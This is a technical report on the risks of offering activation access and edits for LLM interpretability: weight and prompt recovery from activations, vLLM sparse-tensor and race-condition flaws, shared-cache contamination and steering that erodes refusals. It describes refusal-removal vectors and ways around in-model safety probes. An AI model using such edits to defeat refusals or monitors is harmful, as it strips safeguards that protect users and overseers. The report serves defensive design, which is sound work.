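Nonlinear functions can still reveal their weights. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attacked MLPs in small vision transformers by measuring how their outputs curve. A neuron with input weights w responds only to input changes along w, so it curves the output only in that direction. The attacker changes the input slightly and compares the outputs to measure several mixtures of all the neurons' curvatures, then works out which weight directions could have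 produced them.

The recovered directions were close to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94 depending on the activation function. Hasan and Vassilev then fitted the rest of the MLP to further queries and put it into the original model. The resulting model agreed with the original on more than 92% of images.

This attack is much harder on a large language model. It needs 2d² + 1 queries for an MLP with d inputs, or 8,193 in the experiment. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B would need about 33.6 million queries, which would return 275 GB of outputs, and the attacker would have to separate 14,336 directions. Llama's MLPs also have a slightly different structure from the ones tested. The attacker must be able to run the MLP by itself on chosen vectors, which ordinary access to the residual stream doesn't allow.

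A more immediate weakness is that several outputs that look harmless can together reveal both the input and the output of a linear layer. Apart from a simple rescaling, the final residual stream is the input to the output matrix, and the token scores are the result. Similarly, if a service returns an MLP's neurons and the residual stream just before and just after that MLP, the client has the input to `down_proj` and can get its output by subtracting the first residual stream from the second. A provider therefore has to check the access points together.

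A competitor may not need the exact weights, because it can train its own model to imitate the activations. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, trained Llama-3-8B to reproduce the middle-layer activations of two related models, which they treated as closed. They wanted a stand-in for recovering prompts and did not test whether it was a good copy of the model it imitated. For coding prompts, the stand-in raised the token-match score (out of 100) from 18.6 to 29.6 on a medical version of Llama-3, but only from 15.6 to 16.7 on Llama-3.1. The training set had only about 9,500 examples, so these results are weak evidence for or against the risk of theft.

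Dong and colleagues also used activations to identify, with near-perfect accuracy, which of three open-weight families a model came from. A company that had built its product on someone else's open-weight model without disclosing it would reveal this by returning activations.

### Why returning only a probe's score may not help

The obvious way to return less is to run a probe on the server and send back its score. For a linear probe, the score is

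s = v · a

where a is the activation and v the probe's vector. If the client chooses v, it can ask for the first number in the activation by sending (1, 0, 0, …), then for the second, and so on. Any set of independent probe vectors works equally well. For Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 scores reconstruct the whole activation, whether they come from one request or from repeated runs of the same prompt.

Returning only a yes-or-no answer slows the recovery of activations but doesn't prevent it. If the client chooses the threshold, it can find each number by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, much as the attack on token biases does. At 16 answers per number, recovering an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 answers. Refusing vectors that look like unit vectors doesn't prevent recovery either, because random vectors work too.

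Probes chosen by the provider are much safer. Ten fixed linear probes reveal only ten numbers about each activation, however many times the client queries them. But a large enough set of fixed outputs can reveal nearly the whole activation. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from its features, so a client that receives all the active features and has the SAE's decoder can recover a close approximation.

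A small output can also reveal information about a user's input. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. The scores of the most likely answer tokens revealed details of the image unrelated to the question, in some cases as much as direct projections of the residual stream did.

### Recovering prompts from activations

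Clients already know their own prompts, so the privacy risk is to other people's text. A deployed model may have a hidden system prompt, and the activations of later tokens depend on it. Operators may store activations from users' requests or pass them to an outside auditor. In Petals, volunteers' servers receive users' activations directly.

In standard transformers, even a deep layer's activations contain enough information to identify the original prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training by gradient descent. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found none with matching activations.

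The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A 16-bit activation vector from Llama-3.1-70B has fewer possible values than there are 8,000-token prompts, so some of those prompts must share a vector. This gives users little protection, because almost all 8,000-token prompts are gibberish.

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the result into an attack called SipIt. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the tokens in order. The attacker tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. Gradients suggest which tokens to try first, so for Llama-3.1-8B the attack had to try only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

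SipIt requires the model's weights and the activation of every token at one layer. Recovering the exact prompt from the last token's activation alone should be possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave that to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains a model for the easier task of reconstructing a prompt's meaning from a single activation.

Published success rates vary widely:

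| Attack | What the attacker has | Test | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights, all tokens' activations | GPT-2, 20 tokens | 100% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | The same | 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, 10 tokens | 100% |
| Dong and colleagues | The same, from layer 2 | Llama-2-7B, up to 63 tokens | 53% |
| Dong and colleagues | The same, from the last layer | Llama-2-7B, up to 63 tokens | 4% |
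| Dong and colleagues | Activations only | Llama-3.1-8B, 26 tokens on average | 61% |
| Dong and colleagues | Activations only | Llama-3.1-8B, 177 tokens on average | 0% |

The 4% doesn't show that the last layer is private. Dong and colleagues adjust the whole prompt at once, and this search often gets stuck, whereas SipIt checks one token at a time. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran SipIt on GPT-2's last layer and recovered all 100 of the ten-token prompts they tested. Their own method recovered 66.9% to 97.5% of such prompts, depending on how many candidate tokens it considered. It recovered content words almost perfectly, and its mistakes were mostly in common function words. An attacker can also find the mistakes without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token doesn't reproduce the activation.

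Exact recovery is a stricter test than privacy requires, because a reconstruction with some wrong words can still expose a patient's medical details. With access to the weights, Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token-match score of 86.9. SipIt took an average of 549 seconds for a ten-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, a 4,112-token prompt would take about two and a half days on one GPU.

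The attack that doesn't require the model's weights matters most for closed models. Dong and colleagues trained a translation model on pairs of prompts and activations, then used it to recover prompts it hadn't seen from their activations. It worked well on text like its training data and poorly on code. An attacker needs many such pairs, but any client can collect them from a service that returns activations.

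Hidden prompts can leak through token probabilities too. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) combined probabilities from several steps of an answer and in one case raised exact recovery of hidden prompts from 17% to 60%. Returning activations therefore worsens a problem that already exists in APIs that return detailed token probabilities.

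### What this means for stored activations

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should have the same legal protection as prompts. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view that a model's weights aren't personal data, but this concerned training data. The activations from a user's request are much closer to a copy of what the user wrote.

If an operator deletes a user's prompt but keeps the activations, the prompt can still be recovered from them. This mistake could become common as tools make activations easier to store. Yu and colleagues, for example, designed DMI-Lib to export activations from live requests, partly so operators can watch for malicious use.

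No attack is needed to recover a prompt from the files that vLLM's extraction feature produces. According to Schmitt-Ulms, each file contains the prompt's token IDs alongside its activations, and anyone with the model's public tokenizer can convert the IDs back into text. Removing the IDs would be sensible, but it wouldn't make the file anonymous.

### Limiting what the outputs reveal

A provider of a closed model could start by never returning both the input and the output of a linear layer. This barely limits research that needs only the residual stream, but it rules out much of the work that traces a behaviour through individual neurons and attention heads.

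Limits on the amount of data work better than limits on the number of requests, since two long requests can contain enough tokens to determine a matrix. Suppose each client could download 10 MB of activations per day from a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on 1,000 activations | 8 MB | One day |
| Recover one `down_proj` matrix | At least 528 MB | 53 days |
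| Train an SAE on 100 million activations | 819 GB | 224 years |

The cap allows simple probes but stops clients from training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An attacker with 53 accounts could still get the matrix in a day. Carlini and colleagues also raise this problem, and note that preventing it means tracking queries across all users, which creates a privacy risk.

Rounding and noise are less reliable defenses. Hasan and Vassilev found that both greatly weakened their attack at first, but larger changes to the input restored the average similarity to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. If the server adds fresh noise to every reply, a client can repeat a prompt 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Reusing the same noise for repeated prompts would prevent this, but an attacker could still average over many different prompts. Noise most hurts honest researchers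 with small budgets, who can't afford the extra queries.

Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation of the model barely affected their prompt-recovery attack. Random noise in the input embeddings stopped it only at levels that reduced the model's MMLU score to chance. But they studied split inference, in which the rest of the model has to continue from the noisy values. A provider that only returns activations can add noise to the returned copy and compute with the clean original, which would make the researcher's measurements less accurate without affecting the model's answers.

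Providers can also alter token scores to make them less useful for training a copy of the model. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes doing this with a learned matrix. The same approach would be a poor fit for activations because interpretability researchers need the values the model computed.

Providers can also look for suspicious traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an extraction attack may look innocent, so a detector has to examine many together. But honest researchers using an activation service also send thousands of odd prompts and collect activations in bulk, so a detector would probably flag many of these researchers. Carlini and colleagues add that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors.

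Fixed probes give the provider the most protection, but researchers can then ask only the questions the provider has anticipated.

### When the weights are already public

Research services for open-weight models, such as NDIF and Neuronpedia, don't need to guard against weight extraction. They can return the exact activations going into and out of any weight matrix, and need limits only to protect their bandwidth and memory. A company that serves its own fine-tuned version of an open-weight model still risks exposing its private changes to the weights.

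However, public weights make prompt recovery easier. Anyone who obtains activations from an open-weight model can run SipIt on them, whereas an outsider attacking a closed model would first need the weights, a close substitute or enough examples to train an inversion model. The same risk applies to a company that runs vLLM only for its own staff, so it should protect any activations it stores as carefully as the prompts.

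## What can an activation edit do to the server, other users and the model's refusals?

A client that sends only numbers can still do damage, because the provider's code has to unpack them, put them in the right rows and run the model with them. In 2025, security researchers found that vLLM could fail during unpacking.

### The prompt-embeddings flaw in vLLM

Prompt embeddings let a client skip the tokenizer and send the residual stream's starting vectors directly. This amounts to editing activations before the first layer, and the vectors needn't match any token in the model's vocabulary. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, the client saves the vectors as a PyTorch tensor, encodes the file as text and puts it in the request.

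The server rebuilt the tensor with PyTorch's `torch.load` in a mode that accepts only tensors and other plain data. This mode is meant to prevent the kind of attack that SGLang's logit processor allowed. The server then checked that the result was a tensor of 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers and called `to_dense` on it.

That last call was the dangerous one. A sparse tensor stores only its non-zero entries, each with a row and a column, and `to_dense` expands it into a full table. For Llama-3.1-8B, a ten-token prompt fills 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 positions in memory, numbered from zero, and each entry goes to

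position = 4,096 × row + column

An entry with a row index of 5,000 goes to position 20,480,000 or beyond, far outside the table. PyTorch can check for this, but the check is off by default because it takes time, and vLLM hadn't switched it on. A client could therefore write numbers of its choice into memory belonging to other parts of the server.

GitHub's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2025) rates CVE-2025-62164 as high severity and warns that anyone with access to the API could use the flaw to crash the server and possibly run code there. Crashing a program this way is fairly easy, but running code is harder because the attacker has to overwrite something that controls what the program does next. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) listed exploitation as "none" four days after the advisory came out.

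The repair took several attempts. vLLM 0.11.1, listed as the patched version in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164*, only switched prompt embeddings off by default, according to GitHub's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* (2026). An operator who upgraded and then switched the feature on was still exposed. *CVE-2026-56340*, from the security company Tenable, lists 0.13.0 as the first version to include the missing check.

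In August 2026, OSV's *vLLM* (2026) described a way around the check. vLLM switches it on through a setting that applies to the whole process, but one chat request can contain several tensors, and the server loads them at the same time. The loads can interleave like this:

1. The first load notes that the check is off and switches it on.
2. The second load notes that the check is on.
3. The first load finishes and switches the check off again, as it found it.
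4. The second load is still unpacking its tensor, now without the check.

Version 0.26.0 fixed this almost nine months after the original advisory. The OSV entry rates the new flaw's impact as low and limited to availability, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) again lists no exploitation.

The two GitHub advisories differ on when PyTorch turned its check off by default. The 2025 advisory gives version 2.8.0, while the 2026 one gives roughly version 2.0. If 2.0 is right, vLLM releases older than the listed ones may have had the same flaw.

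vLLM accepts prompt embeddings only if the operator launches it with `--enable-prompt-embeds`. According to its documentation, operators should use that option only for trusted users, because a tensor of the wrong shape may crash the engine. A provider that still wants to offer the feature to public clients should reject all sparse tensors. Embedding values are rarely zero, so honest clients don't need the sparse format.

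### Checking a client's numbers

Refusing sparse tensors also helps enforce size limits. NVIDIA's serving framework Dynamo, which can run vLLM, accepts decoded tensors between 100 bytes and 10 MB, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*. For Llama-3.1-8B at four bytes per number, 10 MB is about 610 tokens. But a sparse tensor with a single non-zero entry and a declared shape of 1,000,000 × 4,096 takes up almost no space in the request but 16 GB once expanded. A server that accepts sparse tensors has to check the declared shape before expanding them.

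The shape of user-supplied embeddings has to match the model in every dimension. For images and other non-text inputs, vLLM once checked only the number of dimensions. From version 0.5.5 until 0.11.1, clients could crash an engine serving a multimodal model by sending embeddings whose vectors had the wrong length, even if the model didn't support embeddings as input (NVD, *CVE-2025-62372*). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) suggests restricting access to trusted users or banning all non-text inputs, but notes that a ban defeats the purpose of a multimodal model. A crash stops every user's requests, and vLLM can take up to a minute to restart, so a client repeating the request every minute or so could keep the server down much of the time.

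Converting a client's vector to the model's data type can turn finite values into infinities. For example, 100,000 fits in a 32-bit float, but the largest finite value in float16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504, so converting 100,000 to float16 gives infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), and almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. The provider should therefore check for infinities and NaNs after the conversion. The loading function in vLLM's documentation checks the vectors' data type and number of dimensions, but not their length or whether their values are finite. Other parts of the engine may check these.

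A NaN mostly affects the client that sent it, because the model processes each row separately and attention reads only that request's own cache. But some attention routines ignore an unused cache slot by multiplying its contents by zero, and zero times NaN is still NaN. If the engine gives a client's old cache page to another client without clearing it, a leftover NaN could ruin the new client's answer.

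Very large finite values can also spread. Some servers convert activations to 8 bits using one scale for the whole batch, chosen to make the largest value fit. A common 8-bit format has a maximum of 448 and a smallest non-zero value of about 0.00195. Suppose a client sets one neuron to 1,000,000 just before `down_proj`:

scale = 1,000,000 ÷ 448 ≈ 2,232

smallest non-zero value = 2,232 × 0.00195 ≈ 4.4

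Any neuron value below about 2.2 then rounds to zero, no matter whose request it belongs to. The provider can prevent this by using a separate scale for each row or by setting a sensible limit on the values that clients can set. Nobody seems to have published an attack that works this way, but checking the limit takes only one comparison per number.

These checks don't catch valid requests that take a lot of computation. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), which tests engines with large numbers of unusual requests, found one that increased other clients' wait for their first token from milliseconds to seconds and cut their useful throughput to almost nothing, though the server stayed up. The request added CPU work to the loop that launches each decoding step, and the operating system kept pausing that loop while the GPU sat idle. A provider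 that unpacks or checks clients' vectors should do so in a separate process from that loop.

### An edit in the wrong row

A valid vector can still go to the wrong client. If the first client's prompt in the earlier six-row batch has 20 tokens and the engine has already cached the first 16, only the last four need computing. Rows 0 to 3 then belong to the first client, row 4 to the second and row 5 to the third.

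The first client asks the server to add a vector to its last token. A faulty plugin uses the prompt's token count instead of the current step's, so it selects rows 0 to 19. Python doesn't raise an error when a slice runs past the end of a table, so the plugin gets all six rows and adds the vector to the last one, which belongs to the third client.

For the third client, the model's later layers compute on the edited activation, which may change the next token. They also store keys and values based on the edit, which can affect every later token in that answer. Neither client sees an error, and the first client, who gets an unedited answer, may conclude that the vector has no effect.

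Engines avoid this by accurately tracking which rows belong to which request. Prompt embeddings need similar tracking. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* explains that vLLM stores each client's tensor with its request and then has to align it with the batch.

Bugs in this kind of bookkeeping do occur. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) attributes three bugs to mishandled context or settings for multiple requests. In one, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine couldn't process requests with and without a sampling configuration at the same time. Such a failure is much easier to notice than a slightly altered answer.

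Blum and colleagues verified that ORIGAMI's output matches plain vLLM's token for token when no steering app is running, and that requests in one batch can use different apps. A provider could run a harsher test by giving one test client a very large steering vector and checking whether the answers to other requests in the batch change. If the server applied the vector to even one wrong row, the effect should be obvious.

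### Edited entries in a shared cache

An edit can also reach another client through the KV cache, even if the server applies it to the right rows. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, so engines reuse the cached keys and values for that text. This is called prefix caching. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the engine divides the cache into blocks and identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint:

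block's hash = hash(previous block's hash, tokens in this block, extras)

The extras include the identifier of any LoRA adapter and hashes of any images. The documentation doesn't list activation edits among them.

Suppose a client steers Llama-3.1-8B after the MLP in layer 12, at every token of the prompt. The keys and values up to layer 12 are normal, but those from layer 13 onwards are computed from edited activations. If the hash ignores the edit, the engine stores these blocks under the same hashes as unedited ones. When another client sends a prompt with the same beginning and no edit, the engine reuses the blocks, and the first client's steering vector affects the second client's answer.

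If the unedited request comes first, the client who asked for steering instead gets unedited cache entries for the shared part of the prompt, and the server never edits those tokens. The result of an experiment would then depend on who had used the server recently.

vLLM's documentation describes prefix caching as leaving the model's outputs unchanged. That is true only if the hash covers everything that affects the cached values, and with activation edits it no longer does. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different apps for requests that share a cached prefix. Their system would need this before it could safely offer optional steering to many clients with the same system prompt.

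A provider can fix the problem by adding a hash of the edit (its vector, layers and strength) to the extras. vLLM also has a "cache salt", a value that goes into the first block's hash and so affects the hash of every later block. Its main purpose is to stop clients from using the server's response times to guess what others have sent. The salt is an optional part of each request, and a malicious client could leave it out, so the provider would have to set it.

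Either method gives up some of the benefit of sharing the cache. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 131 kilobytes of cache per token, so each distinct edit to a 2,000-token system prompt would need its own 262 MB of cache. Requests whose edits begin only with the answer could still share the cache for the unedited prompt, but vLLM also caches blocks of generated tokens, which would need separate hashes.

*Improving Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steered entries in the KV cache make the model's answers less coherent over successive turns, though the steering affected only the conversation that requested it. The same mechanism could contaminate another client's request, but no published attack seems to have demonstrated this on a live service.

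### Leaks between requests in one batch

Researchers have demonstrated other attacks between clients in the same batch, though under demanding assumptions. One targets mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens each expert, or subnetwork, accepts per batch. One client's tokens can fill an expert's limited places and displace another client's tokens.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows how an attacker can use this competition to test guesses about a victim's prompt. The attacker fills an expert's buffer until one place is left, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. The attacker runs the batch twice, once with the guess before the victim's message and once with it after. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie for the last place, so their order determines which one gets it, and this changes the scores the attacker receives.

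The attacker needs to control what else is in the batch and in what order, and needs a local model to interpret the scores. An ordinary client of a busy commercial service has little control over the batch. Engines whose experts never reject tokens are not vulnerable. The paper's attack doesn't use activation edits, but they might make it easier, because a client could push its tokens directly towards a chosen expert instead of searching for text that is routed there.

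*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who can change the model's architecture. By adding operations that copy values from one row of the batch to another, the attacker can read other users' inputs and outputs and control the responses those users receive. This attack could happen if a company downloaded a tampered model and served it to its own staff.

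A client could do the same copying by sending an intervention graph with access to the whole batch, but not by sending only a vector, which can't add operations. Küchler and Petrov's defence may therefore be useful for activation services too. It analyses the model's graph before serving to prove that no user's input can affect another user's output. A provider could apply the same analysis to the model joined with a client's intervention graph, although this would be harder if the client's graph chooses rows while it runs.

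### Weaker refusals, with or without intent

Clients can also use edits to change which requests the model refuses. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests. An activation edit changes the computation after the model has received the request, so it can put the model in states that training never covered.

Blum and colleagues' survey includes the best-known result of this kind. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that one direction in activation space accounts for much of the refusal behaviour in the chat models it studied. When Blum and colleagues used the paper's vector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ORIGAMI, it had the intended effect, so batched serving does not prevent such edits from working.

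Clients may also weaken refusals by accident. Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI systems, summarises research on this in *Steering Vector Safety Gap*. According to the summary, vectors meant to change harmless traits, such as openness, often point partly away from refusal and so erode it. This is weak support for a general claim, because it comes from a vendor's summary and the research tested three fairly small and old models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 7B). But if the finding holds more widely, asking clients about their intentions won't be enough, since an honest researcher steering for openness could unknowingly make the model less safe.

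### Safeguards that the edit can't reach

The most direct response is to put safeguards where the edit can't affect them. A separate classifier can read the client's prompt and the model's answer as text, and editing the served model's activations doesn't change how the classifier works. The classifier will still miss some harmful answers, especially if the client can get the model to write in code or an obscure format.

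When a user sends prompt embeddings, the server receives vectors, so an input classifier has no text to check. According to NVIDIA's documentation, if a request contains both text and embeddings, Dynamo uses the embeddings and ignores the text. A classifier that reads only the text field would then approve a prompt that never reaches the model. The provider must either rely on checking outputs or accept only embeddings that it can match to real tokens.

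Safeguards inside the model are easier to defeat. According to Blum and colleagues, Google has deployed probes that detect misuse in user-facing Gemini models, and Anthropic has evaluated cascades of classifiers that use more sophisticated probes only for suspicious requests. If a client can edit activations before a probe reads them, the edit may change the probe's score as well as the answer.

A provider could instead run the prompt and the finished answer through the model a second time, without the edit, and attach the probe to that clean pass. Since the text already exists, the model can process it all at once, which is much faster than generating it. The clean pass must not reuse cache entries from the edited run, and the server has to hold back at least part of the answer until the check finishes.

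Limits on edit size are less dependable. If a server limits each steering vector to length s, a client can still add up to 9s to the residual stream by adding the same vector at nine layers, so the limit has to apply to the total. Even then, no limit is known to keep refusals intact, because an edit's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Size limits mainly prevent extreme edits that make the output incoherent or cause numerical errors on the server.

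A provider that offers a fixed menu of edits can measure how often the model refuses harmful requests under each edit, at the highest strength allowed, and drop any edit that lowers the rate too much. It also has to test combinations, since two edits that pass separately may fail together. Twenty edits make 190 pairs, which is manageable. A service that accepts clients' own vectors can't test them in advance.

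For those services, the remaining option is to limit who can use them. The provider can verify accounts, restrict custom vectors to approved researchers and record every edit. Records of conditional refusal edits on Llama-3.1-8B would take about 16 kilobytes per request, or only 16 GB for a million requests. If an approved account turns out to have been hijacked, the provider can rerun its edits to find out what the attacker obtained.

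These safeguards are much more useful for closed models than for open-weight ones, which people can edit on their own hardware without a classifier or account check. A hosted service still makes such edits easier for people who can't afford to run a trillion-parameter model, so it has some reason to screen outputs on its largest models. Screening an 8-billion-parameter model would inconvenience researchers and do little to prevent misuse, because the model runs on a single consumer graphics card.

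## Which interpretability techniques still work under these limits?

Most techniques that read or edit activations while a model answers still work when the provider writes and runs all the code. Exploratory research is harder to support this way, and the most useful inventory of techniques for serving engines does not cover it.

Before designing ORIGAMI, Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and grouped them under ten representatives. For example, one representative covers four papers that steer several layers unconditionally, and another covers four papers that analyse attention. If each paper is classified by its representative, eight methods write activations unconditionally, seven read them and five write them conditionally.

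Eight hook locations (the paper's appendix lists nine) cover all 20 methods. That is few enough for an operator to build a fixed access point at each location.

But for every method in the survey, somebody has already found the vector to add, the layer to read or the attention heads to watch. None of its ten representative methods computes a gradient, copies an activation from one prompt into another or trains anything new. Researchers do all three when they are still looking for the right layer.

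IBM reports in its slides that vLLM's own extraction feature could support 12.23% of the more than 600 conference papers IBM surveyed, and that IBM's plugin could support 100%. The slides don't explain how IBM chose or scored the papers. According to Ko and colleagues, the plugin has three built-in components, one that saves hidden states, one that saves queries and keys, and one that steers the model. None of them computes gradients, so the 100% figure presumably leaves out methods that need gradients.

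### Probes, SAE features and the logit lens

A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a vector w and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

A client who supplies a probe for Llama-3.1-8B sends 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes. The server returns one score per token, or a single score for the whole answer. The calculation uses only the client's own rows, so it can run in a batch shared with other clients. A client who can choose many probe vectors can reconstruct the activation from the scores, but fixed probes chosen by the provider reveal much less.

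SAE features need a larger tool on the server. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(W h + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 131,072 features, W takes up about 1 GB, far too much to send with a request. The result is small, however. If 50 features are active and each takes six bytes for its number and strength, the server returns 300 bytes per token instead of 8 kilobytes. A client who cares about one feature can send that feature's row of W and use it as a probe.

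SAEs may matter less for monitoring than their size suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that feature maps of this sort generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks like lie detection, and that different teams got different maps of the same model. If this is right, though it is a blogger's summary rather than a measurement, users who know what they want to detect lose little when a provider offers only probes. SAEs are still useful to those who don't know what to look for, since training a probe requires labelled examples.

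The logit lens turns an activation from partway through the model into token scores:

z = W_out · norm(h)

The server can return just the highest-scoring tokens for each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten tokens at each of the 32 layers take about 2 kilobytes per position, compared with 262 kilobytes for the raw activations. But the output matrix has about 525 million weights, so applying it at all 32 layers takes roughly 17 billion multiplications per token, about twice as many as the model itself needs. Desai and colleagues therefore save the activations during generation and convert them to token scores in one batch afterwards.

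The method calculates probabilities over only the tokens it keeps, which makes a layer's predictions look more certain than they are. If a layer gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 2% and 1%, and the tool keeps just those two, it reports 67% and 33%. A provider should instead return probabilities calculated over the full vocabulary, which take no more space. Either way, the client receives token scores from every layer, and these leak information about the output matrix just as ordinary token probabilities do.

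### Steering without sending a vector

Steering with a client's own vector takes another 8 kilobytes, returns ordinary text and can run in a shared batch. The main danger is that it could weaken the model's refusals.

A client of a closed model may be allowed to steer and still have no way to find a vector. The usual recipe requires activations. Desai and colleagues, for instance, subtract the activation for an ordinary response, y⁻, from the activation for the target behaviour, y⁺, and scale the difference to length one:

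v = (y⁺ − y⁻) ÷ ‖y⁺ − y⁻‖

The provider could compute steering vectors itself. The client would send contrasting prompts, and the server would subtract their activations, store the resulting vector and return a name for it. No activations would leave the server, yet the client could steer towards anything that a set of prompts can illustrate, which is far more flexible than a fixed menu. But this protects refusals no better than accepting clients' own vectors, because a client could contrast requests the model refuses with requests it answers.

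Conditional steering needs a second vector c for the test and a threshold θ. It looks like an `if` statement, which is awkward in a restricted graph, but the server can do it with multiplication:

m = 1 if cos(h₁₂, c) > θ, otherwise 0

h ← h + m·r at the later layers

Every row goes through the same operations, and the refusal vector r has no effect where m is zero. The method therefore works with both a shared batch and a CUDA graph. The client can often tell from the answer whether the test succeeded.

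### Activation patching and attention patterns

Activation patching is the basic exploratory tool for finding where a model does something. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second and checks how far the answer moves back towards "Mary".

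Let D be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Then

effect = (D_patched − D_second) ÷ (D_first − D_second)

If D is 3 in the first run, −2 in the second and 1 after patching, the effect is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. That activation carries much of the information about who gets the drink.

A patching test on a 15-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B covers 480 combinations of token and layer. The client sends two prompts, two answer tokens and a list of positions, and gets back one number per combination, about a kilobyte in total. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran their patching test on NDIF this way.

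A provider could therefore offer patching as a fixed tool, even though it is exploratory. Each patched run is an ordinary request with one edit, so the engine can batch many of them together. The engine has to hold the first run's activations, about 4 MB here, until the last patched run finishes. Every inserted activation comes from real text, so the client never supplies a vector. This makes it harder for a client to feed the model chosen numbers and solve for its weights.

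Attention-pattern analysis asks how much each token draws on earlier ones. For one head with query q and keys K, the weights are

softmax(qKᵀ ÷ √d)

where d is the length of the query. Ko and colleagues describe several uses that need only a short reply. One measures how much attention the model pays to its original instructions, since a low share may mean that hidden instructions elsewhere in the prompt have taken over. Another uses a single head to rank the columns of a database by their relevance to a question. With a modified attention routine or saved queries and keys, such tools can run in a shared batch. Full attention tables are riskier to return, because ratios between weights reveal how the head compares tokens.

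Someone also has to find the useful heads first. Ko and colleagues place this step outside vLLM, in an earlier development phase with direct access to the model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but for a closed model the provider has to find the heads or supply a tool for finding them.

### Gradients and circuits

Gradient attribution estimates all 480 patching results at once:

effect on D ≈ (h_first − h_second) · ∂D/∂h

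This takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of 480 patched runs. The estimate assumes that D changes linearly between the two activations, so researchers usually check the largest estimated effects by patching.

Gradient-based techniques return as little data as patching does, but the backward pass doesn't fit an ordinary shared batch because it needs intermediate values that a serving engine normally discards. IBM lists backpropagation to internal states among the operations that standard vLLM can't do or does inefficiently. A provider would have to run the backward pass on a separate copy of the model, as a research service can.

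Returning the gradients themselves would be dangerous for a closed model. Let g be the final activation after normalisation, and let w_Mary and w_John be the two tokens' rows of the output matrix. Then

D = (w_Mary − w_John) · g

∂D/∂g = w_Mary − w_John

The gradient is the difference between two rows of one of the model's weight matrices. Attacks that use token scores can recover this matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation, but the gradient gives the difference between the rows directly. Repeating the request with other tokens would reveal the whole matrix, except for one unknown vector added to every row. A provider should compute the dot product of the gradient and the activation difference on the server and return only the resulting number.

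Circuit tracing goes further and maps a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. Researchers first train replacements for the model's MLPs, built from features somewhat like an SAE's. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. Leaving out attention and normalisation, feature i contributes

aᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to feature j, where aᵢ is the first feature's strength, dᵢ is the vector it writes and eⱼ is the vector that the second feature reads.

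The client could send a prompt and receive a graph of a few hundred features, and text access alone provides nothing comparable. But the provider would have to train the replacement components and run the analysis on a separate copy of the model, and the contributions shown in the graph would expose far more about the model's internal connections than one probe score does.

### Training new probes and editing weights

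Training an SAE takes hundreds of gigabytes of activations, so a provider with a download limit has to train it on the server, using text the client sends. Probes need much less data, and a good design can reduce the amount further.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Prompts to Gemini can contain about a million tokens. Training on activations from such long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

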